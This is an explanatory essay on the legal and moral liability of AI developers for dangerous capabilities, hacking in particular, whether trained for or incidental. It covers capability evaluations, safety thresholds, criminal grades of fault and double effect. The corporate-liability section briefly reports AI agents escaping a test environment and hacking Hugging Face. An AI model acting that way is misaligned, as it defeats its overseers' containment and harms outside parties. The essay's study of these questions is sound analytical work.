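# Should AI developers be liable for dangerous capabilities they did not intend?

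## How AI models come to have dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an AI model's ability to do something that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as attack computer systems or help someone make a weapon. Some models have such abilities because their developers trained for them, while others acquire them as a side effect of getting better at ordinary work like programming or biology. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether this difference should affect what a developer owes if, for example, a criminal uses its model to break into a hospital's computers.

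A *targeted capability* is one the developer deliberately trained for, whether for protective or harmful use. An *incidental capability* is a dangerous one that arises from broad training without anyone aiming for it. The two are harder to tell apart in practice than by definition because of how developers make these models.

### From raw text to a released model

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer has the model predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and computer code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make similar predictions more accurate. To predict a chemistry textbook well, the model needs some knowledge of chemistry, and to predict source code well, it needs some grasp of what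 the code does. The developer doesn't choose these skills individually. The model acquires hazardous knowledge in the same way, because the training data includes security manuals and virology papers unless the developer filters them out first.

The next stage of training is reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and grades its attempts, often automatically by checking whether the repaired program passes its tests. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever earned good grades. Over many rounds the model gets better at planning, using tools and sticking with long tasks. Because the developer chooses the tasks, it can deliberately train a skill such as hacking by including tasks that involve breaking into practice computers. Even if the tasks include only repairs, the model may well get better at hacking, because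 much of the work is the same.

Some developers then fine-tune a finished general model, which means training it further on narrower material. This can add skill. Developers usually train their general models to refuse requests that look harmful, and fine-tuning can also loosen those refusals without making the model any more capable.

Before release, a careful developer runs capability tests to find out whether the model has dangerous capabilities. These tests don't change the model, but they add to what the developer knows about it. The developer then decides who gets access and what safeguards to use, meaning measures that keep the model from using a capability harmfully or keep it away from people who would misuse it. The model's capabilities can still increase after that. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), people have drawn steadily stronger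 hacking abilities out of existing models by running them with better software and more computing time.

### A skill that came with better programming

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at attacking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers tested it. They put the model in a sealed-off environment with a program and its source code, and gave it a short instruction that in effect asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a weakness might be, ran the program to check, and wrote up what it found with a demonstration.

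One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. This was harmless unless an attacker chose a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed. The system then treated one number as both below one limit and above another, tried to write to an invalid memory address, and crashed. The thousand runs that produced this finding and several dozen others cost under $20,000.

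To attack software, an attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a working method of using that flaw. Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had both models try to write exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

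The company said, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." It said they emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. The OpenBSD case makes this easy to believe, because someone who wants to repair that code has to notice the same impossible-looking number as someone who wants to crash it.

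Independent tests support Anthropic's claims about the model's skill. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, a level no model could complete before April 2025. The testers also ran it through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which they estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps against 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems to which the attacker already had access. But the model was still improving at the largest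 computing budget they tried. Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, also judged the model a major advance in exploit development.

Outside testers can measure what a model does, but they cannot so easily check the statement about training. The evidence of what a developer was aiming at is in its own records, in the tasks it chose and the data it bought. The word "explicitly" also leaves some room, because Anthropic did aim at better code and more autonomy, and people in the industry knew that hacking skill tends to come with them. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) had observed that attack and defence often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. So "incidental" is a fair description of Mythos Preview's hacking skill in the sense that the training did not aim at it, but that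 does not show the result was an accident.

### Models trained for the dangerous skill

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also offers models that it deliberately trained in attack skills. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company built GPT-5.6-Cyber on its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It trained the new model to refuse less and to find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that nobody has yet discovered. It also trained the model to develop exploit chains, which combine several flaws into one attack. Only approved security professionals, who want to find flaws before criminals do, can use it. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find two unknown flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and reported them to Google.

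In the published comparison of the two models, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of requests for advanced attack work and Sol completed 1.5%. They were close in skill. The specialised model did better at turning known flaws into exploits, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on another test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote thinner reports. Sol, the general model, did better on the hardest exploit test under standard conditions. The extra training mostly made GPT-5.6-Cyber more willing to do attack work. The company had planned this for the preceding model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), it trained the first preview mainly to be more permissive and did not mean it to be significantly more capable.

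Biology looks similar. OpenAI designed GPT-Rosalind for drug discovery and related research. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), only vetted organisations can use it because the company wants strong safeguards against biological misuse. In OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, an updated version scored 27.5% on a medicinal chemistry test, compared with 25.1% for the general GPT-5.5, and 21.6% compared with 20.4% on genomics. The gap was wider on practical laboratory questions, at 63.2% compared with 55.8%. These tests measure useful science and give little direct evidence about weapons, but they suggest that a purpose-built model gets most of its ability from the general model underneath. A rule that was stricter about targeted capabilities would therefore cover only a fairly small part of the model's ability.

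### Forecasts and thresholds

A developer can foresee a capability it did not intend. Since 2023, the leading developers have published safety policies that list the dangerous capabilities they expect and the level at which each would require stronger protection. When the evaluation group METR compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers had one, and most of the policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

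Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. Each set is called a "critical capability level". Google tests new frontier models against these levels before their first external release, though small releases to trusted testers can be exempt. It also sets an alert below each level to give warning before a model reaches it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

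OpenAI forecast that its models could gain dangerous capabilities before it released models that it treated as having them. The company published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework's two main levels for hacking are High and Critical. A model is High if, for example, it can develop working remote exploits for undiscovered flaws in well-defended systems. It is Critical if it can do this across many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In December 2025, after scores on hacking puzzles had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High. By July 2026, it was treating all three models in a new general-purpose family as High for both hacking and biological and chemical risk, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6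 System Card* (2026).

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, its next general model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it delayed the release, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. On 3 September it released the model with a confirmed Critical rating and stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The general model received this rating before its purpose-trained variant, GPT-6 Cyber, which was also rated Critical when it followed in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026).

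Developers have been good at predicting which kinds of danger will arise but less good at predicting when. In March 2026 Anthropic described its best model as far better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and a month later it had Mythos Preview, which was good at exploiting them too. But a developer that has published a threshold for hacking will find it hard to argue that it never considered hacking.

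### Capability, use and harm

A developer might intend a capability, such as writing exploits; a use of that capability, such as testing a bank's defences at the bank's request; or a harm, such as the bank's customers losing their money. People arguing about "unintended" dangers often switch between these meanings.

OpenAI deliberately gives its security models their capabilities, but intends them only for certain uses. In the GPT-5.5 programme, it offered approved customers help with authorised security testing, while its safeguards continued to block work such as stealing credentials or spreading malware.

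Anthropic says it never aimed to give Mythos Preview its skill at building exploits. Once it knew about the skill, though, the company gave the model to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could use that skill on their own software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the skill was also a main reason for holding back a general release. A developer can therefore intend a use of a capability that it never meant to create. Even if it did not train for the capability, by the time of release it has had to make new decisions knowing the test results.

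A person may also intend a dangerous capability without intending the harm it causes. Someone who sells hacking tools to criminals plainly intends the capability and its criminal use, but it is less clear that he intends the victims' losses, since he might be content if insurance covered them all.

### Five developers

Five imaginary cases show how these possibilities differ. In each, someone outside the company later uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, and the attack harms patients.

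1. The developer trains a general model on broad data. It neither expects the model to be good at hacking nor tests for it.
2. The developer trains a general model on broad data and forecasts that it may be good at hacking. Tests confirm this before release. The developer releases the model anyway, having taken the precautions that were available at modest cost.
3. Everything is as in case 2, except that the developer could have reduced the hazard at modest cost and did not.
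4. The developer trains the model to find and exploit flaws so that defenders can fix them, and offers it to defenders. An attacker gets hold of it all the same.
5. The developer trains the model to find and exploit flaws and sells it to attackers.

The capability is incidental in cases 1 to 3 and targeted in cases 4 and 5. Mythos Preview is closest to case 2, though Anthropic released it far more narrowly than most general models. Astra also belongs in case 2 if its hacking skill was a by-product of general training. GPT-5.6-Cyber fits case 4, except that no attacker is involved. Case 1 must be rare by now among the largest developers, given their published thresholds, and is easier to imagine at a small company that has never hired a security specialist. Whether any real developer belongs in case 3 depends on what counts as a modest cost, which the two sides would dispute in court.

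Cases 3 and 4 are hard to fit under any simple rule about intention. The developer in case 4 was trying to produce the dangerous skill and the developer in case 3 was not, yet most people would probably think worse of the developer in case 3.

### Punishment, compensation and permission

The legal consequences for any of these developers depend on which branch of law applies. In a criminal case, the state seeks to punish the defendant. It normally has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and for serious offences that usually includes the defendant's state of mind (mens rea). In tort, a part of civil law, an injured person sues whoever wronged them, mostly for money. The standard of proof is lower and carelessness is often enough; for some activities the claimant need not show fault at all. Regulators mostly act before anyone gets hurt. They can require a developer to test a model or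 publish a safety plan, and can fine it for failing to do so even if the model never harms anyone. The companies' own safety frameworks have mattered most in regulation: according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The same developer can fare differently under each branch. The one in case 3 might owe the hospital a great deal of money and face no criminal charge, while a regulator fines it over a report it never filed.

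## The law's grades of fault

A prison term can depend on whether the defendant wanted a death, expected it or should have thought of it, so criminal lawyers have had to define states of mind carefully. The best-known American definitions are in the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the section on mental states is mainly for legislatures. The drafters wanted them to replace old words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms. Many states did, and the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *General requirements of culpability* (2022) uses almost the same wording as the Code. Congress never adopted the Code for federal crimes, though federal judges often borrow its definitions.

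### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

A prosecutor has to prove every element of an offence. An element can be the defendant's conduct, a circumstance in which he acts, or a result of what he does. If a statute punishes selling alcohol to a child who then falls ill, the sale is the conduct, the buyer's age is a circumstance and the illness is a result. Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, as reproduced by UMKC School of Law, normally requires a mental state for each element.

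| Grade | Conduct | Circumstances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is his conscious object to act in that way | He is aware that they exist, or believes or hopes that they do | It is his conscious object to cause it |
| Knowledge | He is aware that he is acting in that way | He is aware that they exist | He is aware that it is practically certain to follow |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that he is acting in that way | The same, for the risk that they exist | The same, for the risk that it will follow |
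| Negligence | He should be aware of such a risk | He should be aware of such a risk | He should be aware of such a risk |
| Strict liability | No test | No test | No test |

Suppose a builder knocks down a wall and kills a man who was sheltering behind it. He killed purposely if he wanted the man dead. He killed knowingly if he saw the man there and went ahead because he wanted the wall down. He was reckless if he knew that people often slept behind the wall and didn't look. He was negligent if it never occurred to him that someone might be there, although anyone careful would have noticed the bedding.

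Recklessness and negligence involve the same kind of risk, and the difference is whether the person noticed it. In both, the risk must be unjustifiable, which depends partly on what the person was trying to achieve, so the benefits of an AI model and the cost of making it safer are relevant. The lapse must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so negligence under the Code is much worse than the ordinary carelessness for which a claimant can win damages. If a statute does not specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. Proof of a higher grade always counts as proof of a lower one.

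Section 2.05 allows strict liability only for minor offences, which the Code calls violations, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly wanted it. According to Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict liability to public welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties, and presumes that crimes with severe penalties and stigma require fault. A serious crime of releasing a hazardous model would probably require a mental state too.

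### The same capability at training and at release

In an offence, a dangerous capability can be a result of training a model or a circumstance of releasing it, meaning a fact about the model released. The Code has different tests for results and circumstances, and the difference matters a great deal for incidental capabilities.

A statute could make it a crime to knowingly *create* a model that can break into well-defended networks. The developer in case 2 forecast that its general model might acquire this skill, but knowledge of a result requires practical certainty, so during training the developer was reckless at most. If the crime were knowingly *releasing* such a model, the developer would plainly have the required knowledge, because tests had confirmed the skill by then. Anthropic likewise knew that Mythos Preview had this skill by the time it gave the model to its partners.

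Even a requirement of purpose might not help the developer. Under the Code, a person acts purposely with respect to a circumstance if he is merely aware of it. If a statute punished purposely releasing a model that has the skill, and a court treated the skill as a circumstance, the developer in case 2 would meet the test just as the developer in case 4, who trained for the skill, would. A legislature that wanted to treat incidental capabilities more leniently would have to define the offence by the training or by what the developer made the model for.

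Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* says that the unpredictability of AI arguably shields developers from liability for crimes of their own, because most such crimes require proof that the defendant acted knowingly or wilfully, and a model may do things that its makers did not expect. This argument seems right for a single strange output but is much weaker for a skill that the developer has measured. It is strongest for the developer in case 1, which neither expected the skill nor looked for it. But under section 2.02(7), awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge unless the person actually believes otherwise, so avoiding the test does not always protect a developer (wilful blindness is discussed further below).

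### When a side effect counts as intended

The builder who saw the man behind the wall did not want to kill him, but under the Code he killed him knowingly. In England he may well have killed him intentionally, which is the grade of fault that murder requires there.

The leading English authority is *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. In a fit of anger, Woollin threw his three-month-old son against a hard surface, and the child died of a fractured skull. Murder in England requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, and the prosecution accepted that he had wanted neither. The trial judge told the jurors that they could find that intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder.

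The Law Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter because the judge had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. They approved a stricter direction from an earlier case, *Nedrick*, in which a man set fire to a house and killed a child. Under that direction, when the injury was not the defendant's purpose, the jury may find that he intended it only if it was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he realised this. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, said that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result."

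English judges had tried lower thresholds and regretted it. In 1960 they accepted that foreseeing death or serious injury as "likely" was enough for murder. In 1974, three of five judges upheld the conviction of a woman who had burned down a rival's house and killed the rival's children, but each gave a different account of how probable she had to think the harm was. Lord Steyn described the resulting law as "in a state of disarray". He also admitted that, under his own test, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may escape a murder conviction, since that death was not virtually certain when the bomb was planted. The terrorist would still face a manslaughter conviction and possibly a life sentence.

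Lawyers still argue about whether foresight of this kind is intention or only strong evidence of it. *Woollin*, a law journal comment on the case, took the older authorities to mean that it was only evidence, except where the defendant saw the result as inevitable. In the standard illustration of that exception, a man who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester intends to go there, even if he dislikes the place and only wants to escape his pursuers. Lord Steyn also warned that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law, so it would be unsafe to assume that the murder test applies to, say, an offence about supplying hacking tools.

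American tort law also extends intent to side effects. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is the American Law Institute's summary of the judge-made law on injuries. Under Section 1, reprinted in a casebook from the legal-education publisher CALI, a person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result". Students usually learn this from a 1955 Washington State case in which a five-year-old boy moved a chair just before a woman sat down, and she broke her hip. The court held that he could be liable for battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she was about to sit where the chair had been, even if he didn't want her to be injured.

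So New Jersey criminal law would class the builder's state of mind as knowledge, while a New Jersey civil court that follows the *Restatement* would class it as intent. Someone who says that an AI developer "intended" a harm could be using the word in either the criminal or the civil sense.

### Near-certain harm to nobody in particular

The developer in case 2 is not virtually certain that anyone will attack this hospital. But a popular model may have hundreds of millions of users, and it may be practically certain that one of them will hurt somebody.

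If each of *N* users independently has a probability *p* of using the model to cause a serious injury within a year, the chance of at least one such injury is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to 1 − e^(−*Np*) when *p* is small. Suppose the risk is one in 50 million per user. With 300 million users, the developer should expect six injuries a year, and the chance of at least one is about 99.75%. With 1,000 users, the chance is about 0.002%.

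On a literal reading of section 1, the large developer intends injury because it knows that injury is substantially certain. The *Restatement*'s drafters rejected this reading in their commentary. A landowner who puts up a tall building can predict that some workers will get hurt, a railway company can predict deaths over the years, and a knife manufacturer knows that some customers will cut themselves, but the drafters did not think any of them intends the injuries. They thought the test should apply only where the defendant is substantially certain of harm to a particular person, or to someone in a small group in a limited area. A federal court in Maryland reached a similar result in 1997, when a man who had breathed a colleague's cigarette smoke sued the tobacco company for battery. The company may have known that smoke would reach some non-smokers, but the court found that this general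 knowledge was not an intent to touch him.

One reason for this restraint is that intent would otherwise depend mostly on how many users a developer has. If the developer with 300 million users halved the risk to each of them, the chance of at least one injury would still be about 95%. If the developer with 1,000 users let its risk grow tenfold, the chance would be about 0.02%. The law would then treat the large, careful company as an intentional wrongdoer but not the small, careless one.

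Another reason is that a finding of intent makes punitive damages easier to get. Liability insurance also usually excludes harm that the policyholder intended, which may leave the victims of a small company uncompensated. A finding of intent also pushes aside the question of whether the activity was worthwhile. A large hospital is practically certain to lose some patients in surgery each year, but most people would want a court to ask whether its surgeons were careful, which is a question about negligence.

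The victims' anonymity alone can't make the difference, because someone who bombs a crowded station doesn't know whom he will kill either, yet he clearly intends to kill. The better distinction seems to be that the bomber's single act makes the deaths certain, whereas the developer's near-certainty comes from adding up hundreds of millions of small risks, nearly all of which come to nothing. This distinction becomes less persuasive as the developer learns more. If it discovers that a few dozen accounts are trying to break into hospitals and keeps serving them, the risk no longer comes from the user base as a whole, and the company's state of mind is much closer to that of the boy with the chair.

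The Model Penal Code's test of practical certainty has no express exception for unidentified victims, but prosecutors do not charge bridge builders with knowing homicide just because industry statistics predicted a death. Recklessness fits such cases more naturally. A large and predictable toll is a substantial risk, and the parties can then argue about whether that risk was justified.

### Whose mind counts in a company

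All these tests concern what somebody thought, but most AI developers are companies. The Code defines a person to include corporations where relevant, though a court still needs a way to decide what a company knew or wanted.

US federal courts generally apply *respondeat superior*, a doctrine that makes a company guilty of a crime if an employee, even a junior one, commits it in the course of the job and means at least partly to benefit the company. So if one engineer at an AI company knowingly helped a criminal customer to keep the account, the company could be guilty even if its directors would have opposed it.

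A company's knowledge is harder to establish when no single employee knew enough. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports that the law required. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, and the appeal court approved. Other judges have been less willing to combine employees' states of mind. In a 2009 ruling against the tobacco company Philip Morris, an appeal court wrote that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to an article on agentic AI on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary.

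At an AI company, a tester might know that the model can write exploits, an engineer that its safeguards are easy to get round, and a sales manager that some customers have given false names. If a court pools this knowledge, the company knew that it was supplying an effective hacking tool to people who were hiding something. If the court does not, nobody knew that. The argument for pooling is that a company should not benefit from keeping information divided among its staff, but pooling would convict the company of a state of mind that no human being had. Pooling also works better for facts than for attitudes such as recklessness, which requires somebody to notice a risk and go ahead anyway. Three people who each saw a harmless fragment have not done that.

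English law traditionally required the prosecutor to show that the company's "directing mind and will", in practice usually a board member, had committed the offence. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket had charged more for washing powder than its poster advertised, and the judges held that the store manager's failings were not the company's. Lord Morris gave the reason, quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Corporate crime and the senior manager test*: "In general, criminal liability only results from personal fault." According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), prosecutors could easily identify the one or two directors who ran a small firm, but often found nobody who met the test in a large one.

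Parliament lowered the bar in December 2023 by making companies liable for economic crimes, such as fraud and bribery, that a senior manager commits within his actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to every offence from 29 June 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding about, or actually running, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Job titles don't decide who qualifies. Prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version by May 2026, so it is unclear exactly how far down an organisation's hierarchy the test reaches.

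The English rule is narrower than the American one about whose state of mind can be attributed to the company, but it is harsher in other ways. The manager need not have meant to benefit the company, so a company could in theory be guilty of a fraud against itself. The prosecution also doesn't have to show that the company authorised the conduct or knew about it, according to a commentary on Mondaq. Good compliance procedures are not a defence either, as Hargreaves (2026) notes in *Section 250*.

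The executive who decided to train a model on exploits would very probably be a senior manager, but the person who ran the tests probably would not. In England, whether the company in case 3 "knew" about the hacking skill could therefore depend on whether the test results reached a senior manager. If a developer's safety policy requires test results to go to the people who approve releases, they will have done so.

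Neither country's rule works well when a model carries out an attack that no person decided on. In July 2026, as Slabe recounts, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A person who did the same would have committed several crimes. But both *respondeat superior* and the senior manager test require a human with a guilty mind, and an AI is not an employee. The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed treating an AI's conduct as that of the company that controls it and benefits from it, and inferring the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that such a pattern may be hard to prove. Diamantis's approach could also make the line between incidental and targeted capabilities much less important, because a court would draw conclusions from what the system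 did and might hardly consider what the developer was aiming for in training.

### The five developers on the scale

The table below applies the Model Penal Code's grades of fault, on the assumption that whatever anyone at the company knew, someone whose state of mind counts as the company's also knew. For the capability, it lists purpose if the developer trained for the skill, and otherwise the developer's state of mind at release. For the harm, it lists the developer's state of mind about the injured patients.

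| Case | The capability | The harm to patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Neither expected nor tested for | Negligence at most | Negligence at most |
| 2. Forecast, confirmed, sensible precautions | Knowledge | Probably no fault; recklessness if release was still unjustifiable |
| 3. Forecast, confirmed, cheap precautions left out | Knowledge | Probably recklessness |
| 4. Trained for defenders, obtained by an attacker | Purpose | Recklessness at most; none if the developer controlled access well |
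| 5. Trained for attackers and sold to them | Purpose | At least recklessness; possibly knowledge or purpose |

Only case 1 has the same entry for both kinds of fault. Its developer may have neither, if a reasonable company in its position would not have thought to test. That excuse weakens each year that the leading developers publish thresholds for hacking, but the Code still requires a gross deviation, and a court might not find one in a start-up that had never seen a model do this.

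Cases 2 and 3 are identical in the first column because both developers knew exactly what they were releasing. They differ in the justification for the risk, which depends partly on the cost of precautions. Leaving out a cheap safeguard is good evidence that the risk was unjustifiable, though a prosecutor would still have to persuade a jury that leaving it out was a gross deviation and not merely a poor decision.

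Case 4 shows most clearly why a single grade of fault is not enough. The developer purposely gave the model its hacking skill, but did so to make hospitals safer. It knew that an attacker might get hold of the model, so it was reckless if it disregarded a substantial risk of that without justification, for example by letting anyone with an email address register as a defender. If it checked its customers properly, it may have no criminal fault for the harm. Purpose is the highest grade of fault when the aim is to injure, but acting purposely is not bad in itself, as when a surgeon makes an incision.

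An offence of training a model with the purpose of creating the hacking skill would cover cases 4 and 5 but not case 3. An offence of recklessly causing the harm would cover cases 3 and 5, but would cover case 4 only if the developer's carelessness with access was gross by the Code's standard.

The developer in case 5 is hard to classify. It knows that its customers are attackers, and probably hopes that they succeed, since successful customers come back. It may be indifferent to whether anyone at a hospital is hurt. If it sells to a gang that it knows attacks hospitals, injury to patients may be practically certain, and then it has knowledge. If it sells to hundreds of gangs with no idea of their targets, its certainty is again statistical. That helps it much less than it would help the developer of a general model, because there are no innocent uses to weigh against the risk, and recklessness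 is easy to prove. Whether it is also guilty of the attackers' crimes depends on the law on accomplices, under which wanting the attack to succeed counts for more than knowing that it will happen.

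## Harm that is intended and harm that is only foreseen

Under *Woollin*, an English jury may find that a defendant intended a death if he foresaw it as virtually certain, even if he did not want it. By contrast, the *doctrine of double effect*, which moral philosophers inherited from Catholic theology, holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm he foresees as a side effect of doing good, although causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. A developer that says it never meant its model to be dangerous is appealing to a rough version of this doctrine, which in full requires much more than a lack of intent.

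### From self-defence to four conditions

The doctrine goes back to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, Aquinas agreed that a private person may not intend to kill, but he observed that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended. Someone who kills an attacker in self-defense intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". Aquinas added that a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, however good his purpose.

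Later Catholic writers worked this into a general test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces two traditional versions, which differ little. A person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if:

1. the act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral;
2. he intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not his means of producing the good one;
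4. the good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke (2013), in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, illustrates the conditions with a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. She is heading towards oncoming traffic and children on a crossing, and if she swerves she will hit a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. Swerving a car is not wrong in itself. She wants to miss the children, and she would be glad if the pedestrian jumped clear, since hitting him does nothing to save them. Injuring one person is also a lesser evil than injuring several. So she may swerve, though she must sound her horn if she can. She may not swerve into the pedestrian to avoid a dog, because saving a dog is not important enough to justify hitting him.

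The doctrine only gives permission. The driver does no wrong if she swerves, but it does not follow that she has to.

### The two bombers

Philosophers usually explain the doctrine with two wartime pilots. The terror bomber bombs a town to kill civilians, hoping their deaths will break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber bombs a military target, knowing the blast will kill civilians who live nearby. Both raids are equally certain to kill, and they kill the same number of people. Most people who consider the two cases judge that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly.

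If the civilians unexpectedly survive, the tactical bomber has still done what he set out to do, but the terror bomber has failed and will have to come back. Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) makes the same point with a runaway tram. Its driver steers away from five workmen towards one, and if that man manages to cling to the tunnel wall, the driver does not climb down and finish him off with a crowbar. But a judge who frames an innocent man to calm a murderous mob needs him dead, and must find another way to kill him if the hanging fails.

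Foot did not think this proved the doctrine. Someone who aims at a death makes it more certain, and greater certainty would be a reason to condemn him even if intention did not matter in itself. For the comparison to test intention alone, the bombers' victims must be equally certain to die. Likewise, an AI developer that sells to attackers makes an attack far more likely than one whose model an attacker happens to misuse, so part of what people feel about the two developers may be a response to that difference in likelihood.

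A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, sees no moral difference between two raids with the same death toll. Uniacke reports the usual reply that if only the death toll mattered, it would be right to use an innocent person as a human shield whenever that saved more people. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, who are not consequentialists, have also criticized the doctrine of double effect, and their objections come up later. Under the doctrine, the Allied firebombing of German and Japanese cities was wrong, which is an uncomfortable result for those who accept it.

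### Poisoned oil and poisoned air

Foot gives an example in which a lack of intention does not excuse causing deaths. Some merchants sold cooking oil that they knew to be poisonous, and it killed a number of people. She asks us to imagine that unemployed gravediggers sold the same oil to get work. The gravediggers needed the deaths and the merchants did not, but the merchants were murderers too. A supporter of the doctrine of double effect can agree, because earning a living does not justify causing deaths, whether they are intended or only foreseen. A company that foresees injuries and can offer only its revenue as a justification is in the merchants' position.

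Foot once found the arguments for the doctrine conclusive, but she changed her mind partly because of cases like this one. A hospital can save five patients by making a certain gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who cannot be moved. The doctrine's conditions seem to permit making the gas, because his death would be a side effect that does not help save the five, and more people would live. Yet Foot thought it clear that the hospital may not make it, and she expected that the dead man's relatives would win if they sued. In her view, the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them, so one may not usually injure one person to help others.

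If Foot is right, the benefits of a model do not simply cancel out the injuries it leads to, even when those injuries are unintended. But a developer provides something that a criminal later uses, rather than releasing fumes into someone's room as in Foot's gas example, and Foot thought the duty not to injure people was stricter than the duty to stop others from injuring them. She also thought it was all right to raise a country's level of education even if statistics predicted more suicides as a result. Releasing a useful general model seems closer to raising the level of education than to releasing the fumes, at least if the developer has been careful.

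Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the doctrine by restating it in terms of the victims' role in a plan. He contrasted *direct agency*, in which someone deliberately involves the victims because their involvement serves his purpose, with *indirect agency*, in which he does not. The terror bomber uses the civilians, but the tactical bomber would fly the same mission if they had all moved away. In Quinn's view, direct agency adds an insult to the harm, because the agent presumes that the victims are available for his purposes. Quinn did not forbid direct agency absolutely, but he held that it needs more benefit to justify it than the same harm caused indirectly.

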